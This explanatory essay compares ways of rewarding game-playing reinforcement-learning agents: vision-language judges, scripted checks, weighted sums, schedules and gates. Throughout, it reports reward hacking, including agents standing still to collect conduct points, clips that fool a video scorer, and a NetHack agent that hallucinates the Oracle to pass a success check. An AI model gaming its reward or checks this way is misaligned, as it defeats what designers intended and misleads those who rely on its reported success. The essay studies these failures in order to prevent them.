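*Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* (Schmid and Frosio, 2026) used a judge's answers more directly, with a weaker result, in the racing game Trackmania. The researchers recorded about 21 minutes of human driving. Every 0.3 seconds, a vision-language model estimated the probability that the car was in the middle of the road, that it was moving forward and that it was hitting a barrier. The researchers turned these estimates into returns over the next 1.5 seconds and trained a small network to predict the player's key presses from the images and the returns. A user could then request a return, such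 as a high one for staying in the middle of the road, and the network would choose keys to match.

To test the agent, the researchers read the car's true position from the game, which they had not used in training:

| Request | Time in the middle of the road | Time against a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle | 43% | 9% |
| Avoid the middle | 37% | 11% |
| None (plain imitation) | 45% | 5% |

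The two requests changed the driving slightly in the right direction, but plain imitation kept the car in the middle more than the request to stay there did. The agent followed its instructions well in the first bend, then drifted into situations that the short recording did not cover. The judge's answers may not have been the main problem, since the agent never practised in the game and so could not learn from its own mistakes. The researchers suspect, though, that 0.3 seconds was too long an interval for barriers, because a collision can be over within a few frames.

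Some developers still prefer scripts for the reward when a program can read the game's state. In *Apprentice*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to play nine browser games from the screen. For each game, a small program read the positions of all objects and worked out a good move. These programs succeeded in 93% of attempts, while a large vision-language model playing from the screen succeeded in 16%, so the researchers used the programs to produce demonstrations.

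The programs also supplied the reward in the last stage. The agent proposed several actions for its current situation, and training favoured those that agreed best with the program's choice. The agent therefore got feedback on every step instead of one result after hundreds of steps. Steps counted for more when a simulation estimated that a mistake would matter more. Across 45 tasks, the agent succeeded in 57.8% of its attempts, compared with about 18% for the best of the much larger models the researchers tested. It completed 75.6% of the tasks at least once.

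Zhou and colleagues did not try a vision-language model as the judge, and a model that plays badly might still judge well. But in games where the agent waits on most steps and one mistimed jump ends the run, a judge would have to detect timing differences of a twentieth of a second. The scripts could do this because they read the game's state, but this approach requires a program that can already play each new game.

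### Cost, readability and exploits

| | A model writes or tunes the reward | A model watches and scores |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Training several agents to compare rewards | Running a large model on video throughout training |
| What the game must provide | Quantities that a program can read | Images or video |
| What a designer can read | Every rule and weight | The instruction, but not how the model applies it |
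| How agents exploit it | They trigger a rule without making progress | They produce footage that the model mistakes for success |
| How to repair it | Edit the rule and run it on old recordings | Change the instruction or the images, then test the judge again |

Li and colleagues called the cost of GPT-4 negligible because they used it only between training runs. The cost of using a model to judge play grows with the amount of play it scores. If each judgment costs a cent and covers one episode, scoring the 9,600 episodes of the Bleeding Edge experiment would cost $96, and scoring VPT's 1.4 million episodes would cost $14,000. Scoring every action in VPT would take nearly 17 billion judgments.

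In most of their experiments, Gumbsch and colleagues therefore asked for one judgment at the end of each attempt. They also showed the judge only five frames and had it answer with a single digit, which made it about ten times as fast. However, a single score at the end gives little information about which actions helped, and five frames can leave out a brief mistake.

A judge's plain-language instruction can be harder to check than code, because wording that misdescribes the task may still work. One of Demo2Reward's instructions, for closing a box with its cover, never mentions closing. It tells the judge to look for a box that the gripper has lifted off the table and for a green dot on top. Another calls a blue stick red. Both descriptions apparently matched what the model picked out in the images, and robots trained on the box instruction did about as well as those trained on the alternatives.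 Correcting the wording might have made the judge worse, whereas a wrong colour or a missing condition in code is a bug.

An agent can also exploit a judge that adds several qualities into one score. Suppose a judge in Courier gives up to 50 points for delivering the parcel and up to 50 for careful conduct, and 50 counts as success. A courier that stands quietly and never delivers the parcel then succeeds. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) describes this kind of failure in models that generate videos of robots. Training on general-purpose video scores produced clips that scored highly although the robot had not done its task. The remedy was a gate, a rule that stops good scores on other qualities from making up for failure at the task. In Courier, conduct would count only after a delivery.

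Before training on a judge, developers should test it mainly on failures, including near misses. Even if the judge gives no false positives on 300 failed runs, its true false-positive rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, if the agent succeeds in 2% of its runs and the judge recognises every success, a third of the rewards would go to failures. Developers should also repeat the test on the agent's latest runs, because the agent may have found new exploits since the first 300.

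## Using both kinds of reward together

The Courier script has no term for gardens, and the reward model overrates couriers that stand still. Each avoids the other's error, so a designer may want both. DeepMind used the two kinds of reward in separate stages for SIMA 2. Developers can also combine them within one stage by taking a weighted sum, moving gradually from one to the other, or giving the reward model's reward only to runs that pass a scripted check.

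### Adding the two rewards

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

r = r_env + λ · r_human

Here r_env is the external reward, r_human is the learned reward and λ is a weight the designer chooses. The table shows this sum for the two Courier deliveries and for two runs without a delivery. The reward model gives 0.95 to both runs without a delivery, since neither damages a garden.

| Run | Script | Reward model | Sum, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 10 | Sum, λ = 300 |
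|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers across the gardens with 3 coins | 13 | 0.2 | 13.2 | 15 | 73 |
| Delivers by road | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 19 | 280 |
| Stands by the gate | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 285 |
| Circles the market for 40 coins | 40 | 0.95 | 40.95 | 49.5 | 325 |

Training favours the delivery across the gardens over the delivery by road at λ = 1, but favours the road delivery at λ = 10. The order reverses when 13 + 0.2λ = 10 + 0.9λ, at λ = 3/0.7, or about 4.3. When λ is above 200, standing still scores higher than both deliveries. No positive λ makes the road delivery the best of the four runs, because the coin run scores higher on both rewards. Adding the rewards corrects an error in one only if the run's score on the other is low enough to outweigh that error.

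The threshold of 4.3 also depends on the units, so doubling every number in the script would double the threshold. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) make the same point in *IncentRL* about adding a penalty for outcomes that a designer does not want. They also prove that the external return the best agent gives up is at most the weight times the improvement in the added term. If Courier had only the two deliveries, an agent at λ = 5 would give up 3 points by taking the road, and the limit would be 5 × 0.7 = 3.5.

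The limit is much looser when the added reward arrives at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of up to 1 per step can total 100, so even with a weight of 0.1 it could be worth as much as a delivery. Potential-based shaping would avoid this risk because it leaves the best policy unchanged, but a designer who adds a learned reward for conduct wants to change the best policy.

Weighting the two rewards works poorly when one is much easier to earn than the other. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that language models often concentrated on the easier reward, whatever its weight. In Courier, the agent can avoid every garden from its first run by standing still, but it takes much longer to learn to deliver.

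### A weighted sum in practice

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a weighted sum on a simulated robot that drives to a goal around obstacles. The designer's problem is similar to that in a game. The hand-written reward already encouraged progress and penalised collisions, closeness to obstacles and jerky control. Annotators made 350 comparisons, each between two drives through the same layout, and ticked reasons for their choices, such as safe clearance or a shorter path.

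The researchers fitted a reward model to these answers, froze it, and normalised both rewards before adding them. With λ at 0.2, the robot reached the goal in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for a robot trained on the hand-written reward alone.

The gain depended on how the researchers had trained the reward model:

| What the reward model learned from | Success, λ = 0.1 | Success, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
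| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Preferences, with regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Preferences and reasons, with regularisation | 78.3% | 73.3% |

Preferences alone gave no improvement over the hand-written reward. Another version added regularisation, which penalised large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next. In blind comparisons at λ = 0.2, three annotators chose the preference-only version's drives 23% of the time and the regularised version's drives 82% of the time.

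The tests used only four layouts, so the ranking of the three better versions is uncertain. Still, success rates differed by almost 17 points at the same weight of 0.2. A designer who tunes λ but ignores the scale and smoothness of the learned reward may wrongly conclude that the human labels were useless.

### Moving from one reward to the other

A schedule changes the weights during training:

r = (1 − α) · r_env + α · r_human

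where α rises from 0 to 1. In Courier, the order of the two deliveries reverses at α = 3/3.7, or about 0.81. If α rises steadily, training therefore favours the garden run for the first 81% of the stage. If the designer first divides the script's points by 13, to bring them closer to the reward model's scale, the reversal comes after about 25%.

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, use a schedule like this in a method called ALIGN-GAP. They start with an agent already trained with reinforcement learning to get high returns, and shift it towards the style in ten recorded episodes. The reward model learns to score clips from the recordings above clips from the agent, so nobody has to compare clips. The researchers then subtract the score the model gives to the starting agent's actions in the same situations, so habits the agent already shares with the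 recordings earn about zero.

Without these precautions, the agent could lose its skills. In one HalfCheetah task, the target return was 105. An agent that switched straight to the raw reward model ended with a return near zero, while the ALIGN-GAP agent reached 104.

ALIGN-GAP beat the baseline fine-tuning methods on 17 of 21 tasks. Twelve of the tasks used simulated robots, and the other nine used the Atari games Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Alien. An agent counted as better aligned if its return under the environment's own reward was closer to the return in the recordings.

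Closing the gap often made the agent play worse. In one Pac-Man task, the original agent scored 2,252, the recordings averaged 148, and the aligned agent scored about 282. Scores fell in all nine Atari tasks. In the robot tasks, the return rose in the seven cases where the recordings had a higher return than the original agent, and fell in the other five.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a similar score does not prove a similar style. One Pac-Man agent might score 282 by playing cautiously and another by carelessly running into a ghost. The robot tasks allowed a better test because the researchers had the reward that produced each target style. Measured by that reward, ALIGN-GAP came closest to the target in 10 of the 12 tasks. Without the schedule, it never ranked higher than third out of nine agents.

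The researchers had those rewards because the "humans" in the robot tasks were agents trained with altered rewards. The paper also describes its Atari recordings as human data, but they come from a Google collection of play recorded from DQN agents during training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a schedule can move one agent towards another agent's behaviour, but it doesn't establish that ten episodes of a real person's play would be enough.

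A schedule that ends at α = 1 protects skills during the change, but afterwards the agent trains only on a frozen reward model, which it can still exploit. Stopping at a lower α would keep some of the external reward.

### Letting a script decide which runs count

A gate gives the learned reward only to runs that pass a scripted check:

r = r_human if the run passes, and 0 otherwise

If the check in Courier is delivery, the garden run earns 0.2, the road run earns 0.9, and the other two earn nothing. The designer doesn't have to choose λ, and multiplying the learned reward by any positive number leaves the order of the runs unchanged. Coins no longer count, so circling the market earns nothing. In *GDPO*'s language-model experiments, a gate improved results on the more important goal by more than a larger weight did.

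A strict gate has the usual problem of rare rewards, because the agent earns nothing until it delivers its first parcel. To address this problem, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, also rank the failures. They trained language models on maths problems, using a program to check the answers and a reward model to score them. In their main setting, they rescaled the reward model's scores to between −0.05 and 0.05 for failed answers and between 0.95 and 1.05 for passed ones, so a failed answer could never earn more than a passed one.

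| Reward | Score on easily checked problems | Score on a set that is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Scripted check alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Best of three weighted sums | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Ranking within passed and failed groups | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The weighted sums were hardly better than the check alone. The method in the last row did better partly because it gave more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores varied widely, but it still scored 60.8 and 69.4 without that weighting. Ranking the failures helped more than ranking the successes. *VeriGate* (2026) also reports that, for language models, a gate worked better than mixing the two rewards at every step.

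Maths suits this method unusually well. In a test on 750 maths answers, the best checker passed no wrong answers, though it rejected about a third of the correct ones. If a game's check passes some failures, however, the gate groups them with the real successes.

Ranking failures also brings back some of the reward model's errors. In a batch without a delivery, the courier standing by the gate would get the highest reward, and training would reinforce that behavior. Narrowing the range of rewards for failures may not help, because many algorithms divide each batch's rewards by their spread, which enlarges small differences again.

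### Motif and the hallucinated Oracle

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) used a weighted sum of the two rewards in NetHack. The language model Llama 2 compared pairs of short messages that the game displays, such as "The door opens", and chose the one that suggested better play. The researchers fitted a reward model to its choices on 500,000 pairs and kept the reward model fixed during reinforcement learning. They also divided the reward for each message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in the episode, so that repeating an event soon brought almost no reward.

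An agent trained only on this learned reward got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score. An agent trained on a weighted sum of the two did better still, especially when the weights were similar. The learned reward also made agents less likely to kill the player's pet, which is unwanted but earns points. Agents trained on the score killed the pet 99% of the time, compared with 33% for agents trained on the learned reward.

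Combining the two rewards failed on the task of finding the Oracle. A scripted check gave 50 points when the Oracle appeared next to the agent, and the researchers added the learned reward to help the agent get there. Instead, the agent ate a yellow mold on the first level and hallucinated the Oracle. The paper reports a success rate of about 30%, while Dharna and colleagues give 40%.

The trick takes considerable skill. The agent has to survive for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mold, then kill it and eat the corpse. It must then avoid attacking the next monster, even if the monster attacks, and stay alive until the monster happens to look like the Oracle.

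The faulty reward was the scripted one. Its check read the character on display and ignored whether the agent was hallucinating. But the fault did not produce the exploit by itself, as the different versions of the experiment show:

| Learned reward | Success check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | No meaningful progress |
| From the original prompt | Original | The agent hallucinated the Oracle |
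| From a reworded prompt | Original | The agent went down the dungeon to find the Oracle |
| From the original prompt | Success counts only when the agent is not hallucinating | The agent still succeeded, but less often |

An agent trained on the check alone never became capable enough to exploit it. With the learned reward added, the agent learned to fight and survive well enough to do so. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", where two rewards that cause no such problem separately produce bad behaviour when added together.

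The reworded prompt called for nearly the same judgments from Llama 2, so nobody could have predicted that the new wording would avoid the exploit. Correcting the check is more dependable because it removes the false successes whatever the agent learns.

### Does combining rewards make exploitation rarer?

In the Oracle task, the learned reward was far too small to outweigh a false success. The check had a weight of 10, which made a success worth 500 points. The learned reward had a weight of 0.1, so a message that the reward model scored two standard deviations above average was worth 0.2 points the first time it appeared. A false success therefore earned the same as 2,500 such messages. A gate based on the same check would not have blocked the exploit either, because the hallucinating runs passed that check.

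A stricter rule would reward a run only if it passes the check and gets a high score from the reward model. Suppose 5% of failed runs wrongly pass the check, 10% wrongly get a high score, and these errors are independent. Then 14.5% of failed runs benefit from at least one error, and a weighted sum can reward any of them if the error is big enough. The stricter rule rewards only the 0.5% that benefit from both errors.

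However, the errors may not be independent. In Courier, a script that counts coins and a reward model trained only on deliveries both overrate circling the market. The 0.5% rate also applies only before reinforcement learning, which can make a rare exploit common. The stricter rule also withholds the reward from good runs that either source underrates, which slows learning.

Combining rewards can block an exploit that only one of them scores too highly, if the other has enough influence. It can also make exploitation more likely by training a more capable agent, as it did in NetHack. The researchers found the exploit in the Oracle task by watching the agent play; its success rate alone had looked like a breakthrough. Counting the dungeon levels the agent reached would also have exposed the problem.
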